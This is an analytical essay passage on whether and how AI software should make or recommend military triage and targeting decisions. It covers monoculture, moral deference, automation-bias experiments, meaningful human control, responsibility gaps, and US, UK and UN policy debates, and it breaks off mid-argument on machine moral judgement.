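People may trust a less trustworthy model more. Suppose a medic gives the seat to the comrade in nine close cases out of ten and sincerely believes that she is impartial. One model copies her choices, while another gives the seat to whoever would gain more and so often disagrees with her. If medics trust what resembles them, she will trust the first model more, although the second is much less likely to break the law. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) similarly criticizes software that advises people by applying their own moral principles, because the advice will hardly improve anyone whose principles are bad.

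Developers can check a model's survival estimates and test it for bias. But when medics disagree about values, people cannot use a record of right answers to judge whether to trust either the model or the medic.

It also matters whose trust the army is seeking, because the medic must live with the decision but it could kill A or B, who chose neither her nor her profile. Emergency patients rarely choose who treats them, so their lack of choice doesn't by itself rule out a machine. But they accept strangers partly because training, licensing and law limit what a stranger may do to them. If the medic trusts the software because it shares her priorities, that gives a prisoner no reason to trust it.

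Public opinion is some guide to what patients might accept. *Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2023 survey answers from 30,994 internet users in 35 countries. People were most willing to give AI the role of companion, followed by mental-health adviser, children's teacher and doctor. Even after the researchers adjusted for personal attitudes, countries differed by nearly 30 percentage points, so a medic and her prisoner may well come from populations with different views. The strongest predictor of willingness was general trust in online information, which is little evidence of whether a particular system deserves trust. The survey covered diagnosis rather than triage, and people may have changed their minds since 2023. Yankouskaya and colleagues also distinguish accepting a tool from giving it authority, since someone may think an AI system technically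 capable and still not want it as their doctor.

### Which profile the software carries

A has an 80% chance of survival if the software's profile prioritizes the greatest gain, but only 30% if it prioritizes the medic's own unit, even though A himself is the same in both cases.

Whether he is sent already depends on which medic reaches him, since six of the ten would send him and four would not. But nobody plans which medic is nearest, whereas an army chooses which profile to load. It could avoid this kind of luck by loading one profile everywhere, but then it would repeat the same contestable choice for every patient.

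The table compares the three arrangements over 100 pairs of casualties like A and B.

| Who decides | A's chance of survival | B's chance of survival | Expected survivors among 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ten medics, at random | 60% | 74% | 134 |
| One profile everywhere: greatest gain first | 80% | 60% | 140 |
| One profile everywhere: own unit first | 30% | 95% | 125 |

A uniform rule leaves more survivors than the mixture if the army picks the first profile, and fewer if it picks the second. The mixture limits both the damage from a bad rule and the benefit of a good one.

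An algorithmic monoculture is a field in which a single algorithm makes all the decisions of one type. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines the most prominent objection to it, which the philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors have pressed. An applicant rejected by one employer for a silly reason can try the next, but if every employer uses the same software, that reason may shut the applicant out of all of them.

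Hedden and Raghavan reply that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. An applicant whom the first employer ranks second may be the next employer's top choice among those who remain. The same applies to evacuation. If there is one seat, one of the two casualties stays behind whichever profile is used, and that casualty may get the next seat.

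The reply is weaker when software wrongly judges that a casualty is beyond saving, because the hospital may have a free bed. Medics normally sort patients again at each stage, so they have a chance to catch such errors. Suppose three medics examine a woman who could be saved, each with an independent 20% chance of marking her expectant (beyond saving). All three will be wrong in only 0.8% of cases (0.2³). If one model with the same error rate sorts her at every stage and her readings don't change, it will repeat its first answer, so all three judgments will be wrong in 20% of cases.

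Fairness is another reason for variety. The philosopher John Broome holds that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, each should have an equal chance of it, and that people with slightly weaker claims should still have some chance. Hedden and Raghavan doubt the second part, and note that job applicants have unequal claims because some are better qualified. It is harder to say that claims are unequal in triage, where medics may disagree about whose is stronger. If one profile is used everywhere, the casualty it ranks lower has no chance of the seat, even if four in ten medics would have sent him.

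### Shared software and lost accuracy

Uniformity can also lower the quality of decisions when there are right answers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. Their result holds under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about first place, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use, whatever the other does. Yet if both use it, their two hires together are worse than if both had ranked the candidates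 themselves.

A triage example with invented figures shows how this can happen. Two helicopters, each with one seat, land in random order. Two of the three casualties would benefit equally from a seat, and the third, D, would benefit little.

| Who ranks the casualties | D ranked first | D ranked second | D ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each crew's own medic | 5% | 25% | 70% |
| Shared software | 1% | 21% | 78% |

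If both crews use the software, they take the top two names on one list, so D gets a seat 22% of the time. If each crew relies on its own medic, the first medic takes D 5% of the time. Otherwise, the second medic chooses between D and one better candidate. She takes D whenever she ranks D first, and in half the cases where she ranks D second, because the casualty she ranked above D may already have gone. She therefore takes D in 17.5% of the cases where the first medic didn't. Altogether, D gets a seat in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.175, or about 21.6%, of evacuations. Each medic makes more mistakes than the software, but the second medic's fresh judgement offsets them.

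The difference here is under half a percentage point, and Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a loss can occur but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses a different model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Both papers assume that some candidates really are better than others. This assumption is reasonable when the question is how much a casualty would gain, but not when medics dispute how much loyalty should count.

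An army could try to keep the benefits of independent judgement by combining several algorithms into one system. Hedden and Raghavan show that such a combination can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, though they are unsure whether anyone could build it in practice. Loading different profiles onto the same language model might not preserve those benefits. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research suggesting that systems with shared components tend to fail the same people.

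### Limited and unlimited delegation

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* treats delegation as a choice under uncertainty. The person delegating compares the outcomes she expects if she decides with those she expects if the machine decides. The result depends on how closely the machine shares her values, how accurate its beliefs are, and which acts are available to it (its "reach").

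In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she decides for herself, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob learns one amount that the box does not contain before he decides. If he shared Alice's values, letting him decide would be worth about 2.33 to her. But Bob values every amount either 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens the box when she would want it shut and sometimes leaves it shut when she would want it opened. Based on the paper's list of his choices, delegating to him is then worth only about 1.92, so Alice should decide for herself. Bob's extra knowledge would have justified delegation if their values had been closer.

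The answer can also change when the machine has options that a person lacks. Bob might be able to open better boxes that Alice can't, just as a rescue robot might reach casualties under fire whom no medic could reach. But the extra options can make things worse if they are harmful.

Unlimited delegation means that Alice would let the agent decide in every possible situation rather than choose any option herself. Even when the two share all their values, this requires what the paper calls total trust. Let X be any quantity, such as the number of survivors if A gets the seat. Write E(X) for the agent's estimate of it and E_π for the estimate made by the person delegating. Then for every X and every number t,

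E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

In words, if all she learns is that the agent expects at least t, she must expect at least t herself.

The requirement is even stricter if the person delegating and the agent may have different values. Once she learned exactly what the agent believes and wants, the agent would have to share every preference she then had between two acts. Otherwise, she might face a choice between only two acts where they disagreed, and she would regret having delegated the decision.

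Limited delegation requires much less. In the paper's example, Alice is betting on rain, which she thinks is 50% likely. The agent will estimate either 60% or 40%. She considers it far too cautious, because she is sure that it will rain if the estimate is 60% and that it won't if the estimate is 40%. Suppose a ticket costs 55 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. Alice would refuse it on her own, but the agent would buy it if the estimate is 60%, so she expects to gain 22.5 cents by delegating. At 90 cents neither would buy, so delegating makes no difference. At every price, she expects to do at least as well by delegating, even though she and the agent still disagree. After seeing a 60% estimate, for example, she would want the 90-cent ticket that the agent refuses.

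For a medic, this reasoning supports handing over narrow tasks in which accuracy matters most, such as ranking casualties by how fast they are losing blood. DARPA chose to study difficult decisions, where values differ most and so better information helps least. According to the paper, people could also learn through repeated trials whether an agent serves them well, but this works less well as the stakes rise.

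The model is also limited when the decision affects other people, because it measures everything by the values of the person who delegates. A medic who prefers her comrades may rationally let a machine that also favors them allocate the seat, but that gives A no reason to accept the result.

### Taking a moral judgement on trust

If the medic lets software settle the contested part of the choice as well as supply the survival figures, she is relying on it for a moral judgement. Philosophers call this moral deference, and many find it odd even though relying on others for facts is normal. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) gives the example of someone who wonders whether eating meat is acceptable, asks a friend and simply adopts the answer.

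Hills explains the oddity by distinguishing moral knowledge from moral understanding. People with moral understanding can follow an explanation of why something is wrong, give it in their own words and reach the right conclusion in similar cases. They usually have to develop these abilities through practice and can't get them from someone else's verdict. Hills also thinks an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. On this view, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth.

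Sarah McGrath, who wrote *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), has used the oddity of deferring to others on moral questions to challenge moral realism. If there are moral facts, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests instead that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deference to an equal, which people generally find suspicious.

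Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) denies that there is any general problem with taking moral advice, which people often do and are often right to do. In one of Sliwa's cases, Susan's friends keep playing pranks on a new girl, and Susan can't tell whether it has become bullying. She asks someone else, partly because she may be making excuses for her friends. An adviser can be less biased than the person asking, or more practised at drawing a particular distinction, as an experienced doctor is at reading X-rays. David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*. He argues that, other things being equal, people have a duty to reduce their risk of acting wrongly, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer.

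The two sides disagree less about emergencies than about ordinary life. Hills accepts that some people should do as they are told because their judgement is poor, and this may include a medic who has been awake for 30 hours. Robert Howell thinks that moral deference reflects badly on a person's character, but in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* he allows that the risk of acting wrongly may almost always outweigh the value of not deferring. A medic should defer when that would save a casualty, even if it means acting with less understanding.

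Even in an emergency, deference makes sense only if the adviser is in a better position to judge. A model matched to the medic copies her biases and has learned from her experience, so neither of Sliwa's reasons for deferring applies to it. At best, when she is exhausted, it can judge as she would if she were rested. She would have more reason to defer to a model of a senior surgeon on medical questions, but skill in surgery doesn't show that the surgeon is right about loyalty.

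She should also consider what she can see for herself. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues against blind deference, even to accurate systems, and defends a "total evidence" view, in which people weigh a system's output together with everything else they know. If she finds a wound that the sensors missed, she has a reason to doubt the software's ranking.

Hills's concern still applies before and after the emergency. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* warns that people who leave moral decisions to AI risk losing the ability to make them. An army that lets exhausted medics defer to AI could still have them work through hard cases in training.

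### Returning hard cases or showing the disagreement

Software could decide the clear cases and return the contested ones to a person, so it need not apply one medic's values to every case. Developers could train it on soft labels and let it act only when it predicts that at least 90% of medics would agree. If six of the 40 casualties at the base fell below that level, the medic would spend 12 minutes on those six instead of 80 minutes on all 40.

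This depends on the software identifying which cases are contested. If every medic who supplied labels came from one army, the software may treat a preference they all share as settled. It also needs a default in case nobody answers before the helicopter leaves. Whoever sets the default has to choose between A and B in advance, which is the choice the developers were trying to leave to the medic.

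Alternatively, the software could show the medic the six-to-four split and each group's reasons. This suits Hills's account better than a bare recommendation, because she can assess the reasons and see that one of them, loyalty to a comrade, is unlawful. But she needs time to read them, and a driver with little training may need an instruction instead. If nobody is there to read them, the software still needs a rule for choosing.

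### Weighing rival moral views

William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of one such rule in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The chooser gives each moral view a credence, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be correct. She multiplies each credence by how much better one option is than another according to that view, then adds up the results.

Suppose the medic has 60% credence that she should save the most lives and 40% that she should be loyal to her own unit. These are her own degrees of confidence, and needn't match the six-to-four split among the ten medics. On the first view, A is better by 0.15 of a life, the difference between 1.40 and 1.25 expected survivors. On the second, B is better by some amount s, measured in lives. The advantage of sending A is

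0.6 × 0.15 − 0.4 × s = 0.09 − 0.4s

B is the better choice only if s is greater than 0.225. She should send A if leaving a comrade behind is as bad as losing a tenth of a life, and B if it is as bad as losing half a life.

| Credence in loyalty | Stake at which B starts to win, in lives |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.225 |
| 20% | 0.60 |
| 1% | 14.85 |

She can't get s from the calculation, because there is no agreed way to weigh loyalty against lives. The last row also shows the danger that a view she thinks almost certainly false could still decide the matter if it held that abandoning a comrade is worse than 15 deaths.

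She could avoid the exchange rate by following the view she finds most likely, which would mean sending A. That would minimise her chance of acting wrongly but ignore how serious each possible wrong is. Or she could put both views on a common scale, giving 1 to each view's highest-ranked option and 0 to its lowest. With only A and B to choose from, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4.

If sending nobody is added as an option, the scores for saving the most lives become 1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for nobody, because the expected numbers of survivors are 1.40, 1.25 and 0.90. The scores for loyalty are 1 for B and 0 for the other two, since both leave the comrade behind. B's total rises to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82, while A's stays at 0.6. The decision therefore changes from A to B, even though every medic rejects the added option.

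Article 12 rules out loyalty as a reason, however confident the medic is in it. She might instead have 40% credence in a view on which only the risk of losing both casualties matters. Giving B the seat would lower that risk from 8% to 3.5%. This 4.5-point reduction would be worth more than 0.225 of a life only if losing both were worse than five deaths. Medics could disagree about whether it is, even if they agree on every survival figure.

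## Human approval and responsibility for the outcome

An army could let software choose which of two casualties to evacuate and still require a medic to approve the choice. The screen shows "send B", she presses a button, and the crew loads B. The record then lists her as the person who decided, but she may have had no time to look at A, or no real power to refuse.

### When approving amounts to deciding

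If a medic examines casualties A and B, considers the risk of losing both, and agrees with the software's recommendation to send B, she has made the choice herself. If she approves because the software has usually been right, she has decided to rely on it, which may be sensible, but she hasn't judged between A and B. If she approves because her commander punishes anyone who overrides the software, the commander has in effect delegated the choice to the software and made her approval a formality.

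The records of these three approvals look the same. Approval rates don't help much either, since a reviewer who accepts 100 recommendations out of 100 may be checking an excellent system or not checking at all. An army could test whether reviewers are checking by planting recommendations it knows are wrong, such as one to evacuate a man who has already died. If 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong, human review could leave two errors or nine, depending on whether the reviewer catches eight or only one.

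### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control is the standard that people must understand a system well enough, and have enough time and enough power over it, for its actions to count as theirs. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the best-known account of it in 2018. They set two conditions, which apply to the whole system of people and machines.

- *Tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons, and to the facts that bear on them.
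- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for it.

A hypothetical reviewer has 20 seconds for each proposed strike. One way to test tracking is to ask whether she would refuse the strike if the building were a school and everything else stayed the same. If she would notice and refuse, the system responds to that reason. If the file doesn't show that the building is a school, or she has no time to open the photograph, the strike goes ahead whether or not it is one.

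Tracing may also fail, because the reviewer may not know how often the software is wrong or whom its developers labelled as a fighter. The outcome then doesn't trace back to her, but it may trace back to the commander who set the 20-second limit, if he knew what errors to expect. The commander's possible responsibility matters for Gaza, where officers described reviews of about that length. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the accounts of such short reviews were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

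On this account, having a human reviewer doesn't by itself determine whether people control a system. Officers who test an air-defence system thoroughly, and limit where and when it is allowed to fire, may control it better than a hurried reviewer controls a list of targets.

The two conditions leave open whose reasons count when people disagree. Software that sends B to avoid losing both casualties tracks the reasons of some medics but not others. Control also doesn't make a decision right, since a system could track a commander's wish to leave prisoners untreated.

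### Random advice about whether to kill

Reviewers may defer to a machine even when they are not under time pressure. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had participants operate a simulated drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with either an enemy or a civilian symbol. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had unlimited time to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

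The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its advice was random. They never learned whether any answer was right, because the researchers wanted to model decisions where the right answer is unknown.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Initial answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
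| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people did worse than chance after the robot disagreed with them. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when the machine only displayed text.

Deferring was more reasonable than these results make it look. Participants rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. If someone who is right 72% of the time disagrees with an adviser who is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the adviser is right in 78% of cases. If the adviser answers at random, the figure is 28%. Participants had no results to show them which kind of adviser they had.

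The participants were students and members of the public, and the task was not meant to resemble real targeting. The experiments therefore show that people can defer heavily to a worthless adviser, but they do not measure how often trained analysts do so.

### Knowledge and military training

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

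Participants changed their answer in 23% of these rounds. When the suggestion came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and more knowledge corrects this. But a person who changes fewer answers may also be ignoring good suggestions. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of five practice questions right, barely better than guessing, so many had reason to want help.

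Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the comparison group. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the comparison group responded almost the same way to tested and untested advisers.

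This is encouraging for armies that rely on human review, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The cadets answered three years later than the public, came from a single institution and got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public. The estimates are adjusted for practice scores, but this can't remove every difference between the groups.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust, because people counted as following advice only if they changed their answer. Judging by the number of trials, the total seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

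Too little trust in an automated system can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, by contrast, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

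Neither aircraft study tested whether people fail to act because a machine gives no warning. That kind of automation bias is closer to what officials described after Minab, where some staff expected Maven to flag old intelligence.

More accurate software may also make human checking worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more such errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If software is wrong once in 200 cases, a reviewer who handles 40 cases a day sees one error every five days on average, so on most days she has no error to catch.

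### Measuring control in a triage game

People's own sense of control may not reveal the problem. At TNO, a Dutch research organisation, Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure meaningful human control in a simulated pandemic. Twenty-one people without medical training played a physician who had to assign 16 patients to three intensive-care beds, six ward beds or home treatment. Each player first worked alone. In later rounds, software gave advice, handled the patients the player delegated to it, or sorted all the patients by the player's stated priorities.

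The researchers measured whether players felt in control and whether decisions followed ethical guidelines and matched the player's own values. Decisions followed the guidelines most often when the player and the software divided the patients between them, and next most often when the software only advised. Software that sorted all the patients did not follow the guidelines significantly more often than players working alone.

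Yet players' ratings of their own control didn't differ significantly between the arrangements, even when the software made every decision. With 21 players, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Players did report a lighter moral burden when the software decided. An exhausted physician might welcome that relief, but it could also mean the players no longer saw the choices as theirs.

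The lack of ground truth caused problems for the other two measures. One medical expert decided which choices complied with the guidelines, so another expert might have produced different scores. To learn players' values, the researchers asked whether age, gender, marital status and profession should affect priority. The match between these answers and the choices made was close to zero in every arrangement, even though the researchers had programmed the software with the answers. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their way of asking about values was unsuitable.

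### Reviewing a choice that has no agreed answer

An analyst who doubts that a building is a barracks can check the file against a recent photograph, but a medic who doubts that B should go first has nothing similar to check the software's recommendation against. Her disagreement with the software doesn't show that either of them is wrong.

She can't learn from results either. If Holbrook's participants had received feedback, 12 rounds would usually have been enough to show them that the robot's advice was random. An adviser who is 90% accurate gets at least nine of 12 answers right 97% of the time, and a random adviser only 7% of the time. The contested part of a triage decision can't be scored this way, however many cases she sees. If B dies in the helicopter, his death may be evidence that the survival estimate was too high, but not that loyalty or danger deserved more weight.

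Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, tested advice on a question of this kind. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a humanoid robot as their assistant and 21 with a person. They then had to choose, in a fictional war, whether to sacrifice soldiers to save civilians or civilians to save soldiers. The five options ranged from saving all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers, with about 4 million deaths.

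Thirty cadets changed their answer after the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths. When it then advised them to minimise civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original answer. Initially, 49% of the cadets advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human changed their answer.

The advice contained no new facts, so many of the cadets' judgements depended on which consideration the assistant had mentioned last. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds just because they were asked again. Others may have heard a good argument. Without an agreed answer, it is hard to say which changes were improvements and which were automation bias. The cadets' explanations help somewhat, because a cadet who cites a duty to protect civilians has weighed the choice, while one who cites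 only trust in a teammate may not have.

An AI can also influence people's decisions after they stop using it. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the help ended. They also showed the bias on evenly balanced images, where neither classification was better supported. If medics pick up a model's priorities in the same way, their later answers will seem to confirm the model, and developers who train on those answers will reinforce those priorities.

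Reviewers can still check the facts behind a recommendation and refuse one that rests on a forbidden reason, such as a prisoner's nationality. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. Having people record an answer first will probably not be enough, because participants in their research did that and still reversed most of the answers the robot disagreed with.

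### The responsibility gap

If a reviewer had no real control, it may be unfair to blame her for the result, and it isn't obvious who should take her place. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she could foresee and control it.
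2. The makers and users of a machine that learns can't always foresee or control what it does.
3. So such a machine will sometimes cause harm for which no person is responsible.
4. Armies may fight only in ways that leave someone responsible for the deaths they cause.
5. So armies should not use such machines to kill.

Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the weapon itself could be held responsible when the weapon attacks the wrong target. The programmers may have warned the army that this could happen. The commander didn't choose the target it attacked. The weapon can't suffer, so punishing it would be pointless.

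The second premise is plausible for particular targets. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that the person operating an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. But people can foresee a risk without foreseeing which accident will happen. A commander who knows that a weapon misidentifies one target in ten, and releases it near a crowded market, is responsible for taking that risk even if he didn't know which civilian would die.

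A defender of Sparrow can point to a commander who did everything right, but whose weapon killed a child despite thorough tests and a very low expected error rate. Blaming him seems unfair. It would seem equally unfair if a well-maintained bomb had killed the child after a fin broke, yet few people conclude from such accidents that armies may not use bombs. Anyone who accepts those bomb deaths as blameless accidents has to reject the fourth premise or explain why a mistaken choice of target is different from a broken fin. One answer is that somebody should always be responsible for selecting people to kill, but not necessarily for a mechanical failure.

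Developers can be responsible for some harm because they choose the labels, test the software and describe its limits. Their responsibility is often hard to establish when many people contributed and the army supplied the data. After Minab, for example, Palantir denied responsibility for the data its software relied on. American law also often protects military contractors who followed the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers they knew of.

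The law of war makes a state responsible for violations by its armed forces, even when no individual is at fault, and can require it to pay compensation. This gives victims a party to claim against, but it doesn't identify anyone who deserves blame. State responsibility also works poorly when a state rejects findings against it and withholds its own investigation.

The argument therefore shows how the wrong person might end up answering for such deaths, not that nobody can. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The reviewer with 20 seconds fits this description. Her signature seems to close the responsibility gap, while the people who set her workload and chose the software's cut-offs escape attention.

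### Blame when the standard is disputed

Blame is hard to assign when experts disagree about the standard, even if no machine is involved. Of the ten officers asked about the rocket launcher, five would accept four expected civilian deaths and five would not. Suppose one of the first five orders the strike and four civilians die. He foresaw the deaths, controlled the weapon and made the decision himself, so there is no responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. Yet half of the officers would have refused, and a court applying the reasonable commander test would probably not convict him.

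The person who chose the limit for the strike is responsible in the sense that he can be asked to explain the strike, but people disagree about whether he did anything wrong, and better control over weapons can't settle that disagreement. A developer who chose the same limit for software would be in a similar position, but her choice would apply to many strikes, and she might never hear of most of them.

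Software could make blame harder to assign by changing what counts as reasonable. If a commander follows a recommendation and civilians die, he can point out that his army approved the system. But if he overrides it and soldiers die, he is on record as having ignored the advice, so he has a reason to approve recommendations even when he doubts them.

Software can leave better evidence than a commander's private sense of what is excessive, which may never be written down. If a program contains a limit of 15 civilian deaths, a court could read that limit, and investigators could ask who set it and why. This helps only if the army keeps the records and lets outsiders see them.

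### What the United States requires

The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt, including supervised ones that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

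The wording is flexible because a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, while planners of a strike on a city may have weeks. Critics object that "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon to judge its own compliance. The directive governs weapons, so software that only recommends targets mostly falls outside it, even if a reviewer barely checks the recommendation.

In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for reliable, steerable and controllable systems. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of Bloomberg's report on targeting doctrine.

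The targeting doctrine revised that April argues, in passages quoted by NDTV, that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Mail.ru's Russian summary, *Bloomberg*, adds that the doctrine tells forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

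### The British debate

Britain's defence ministry uses similarly flexible language. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can mean supervising a weapon as it operates or setting its limits beforehand, so a person need not select each target.

In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the UK government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, arguing that meaningful policy required one. The government declined. Its approach lets officers adapt human involvement to the weapon and the situation, but also makes it hard for Parliament to tell when the ministry has broken its own rule.

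The argument resumed in November 2026, when Overton (2026), writing on behalf of the charity Action on Armed Violence, raised concerns in *Autonomous military targeting* about Britain's plans. The concerns included human control and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. The missing records also hinder review, because officers who never learn whom a strike killed can't find out which approvals were mistaken.

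### The Geneva talks

Before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be binding. In an earlier draft, from May 2025, the group told states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", according to Kahn and colleagues.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most states at the conference wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the two-year mandate is to "develop" an instrument. The expert group may still recommend a binding protocol, according to A News.

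Supporters of a treaty want limits on autonomous weapons before armies depend on them. The ICRC proposes banning those that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting the rest. It noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames years of delay on states that used the convention's consensus rule to block progress.

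The United States argued in earlier rounds that the existing law of war covers these weapons, and that more precise weapons could reduce civilian deaths. It has instead promoted a declaration that is not legally binding, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. The declaration asks states to train personnel well enough to reduce the risk of automation bias. Such training may help if the West Point results hold up.

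### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI can also try to limit how it is used. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but in February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

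Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be needed for national defence. He objected that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, so using them would endanger soldiers and civilians. A company that knows how its model fails has some responsibility to refuse such a use, especially if developers are to answer for the harm.

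The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in weapons that operated without human involvement, and that a private company should not dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Elected governments answer to voters and courts in a way that Anthropic doesn't, and a commander needs to know that a supplier won't withdraw a tool during a war. But these points support the government's right to choose another supplier more clearly than they support penalising a company for declining a contract term.

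The two sides' stated positions on weapons were closer than their quarrel suggests, since both expected a person to remain involved. Anthropic's limit still allowed Claude to help prepare targets for an officer to approve. The protection it gave civilians therefore depended on whether the officer had the time, information and authority to reject a target.

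## Whether life-and-death choices should be closed to machines in principle

Anthropic refused to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons because it thought current models were too unreliable. That objection would no longer apply if models improved enough. Some philosophers and lawyers go further and hold that machines should not choose who lives or dies even if they choose as well as people do.

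Two imaginary machines help test the arguments. One, the striking machine, flies over a battlefield and chooses which people to attack. The other, the treating machine, chooses which casualty gets the last seat on a helicopter. When a choice has a right answer, each machine gets it wrong once in 100 cases, as often as a careful person would. When experts disagree, each picks an option that some of them would defend. Nobody approves the individual choices.

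### Moral judgement without written rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. One concerns what machines are able to do:

1. Nobody can write down rules that give the right moral answer in every situation, because applying a rule well takes judgement.
2. A machine can only follow rules that people have written down.
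3. So a machine will make moral mistakes that a person of good judgement would avoid.

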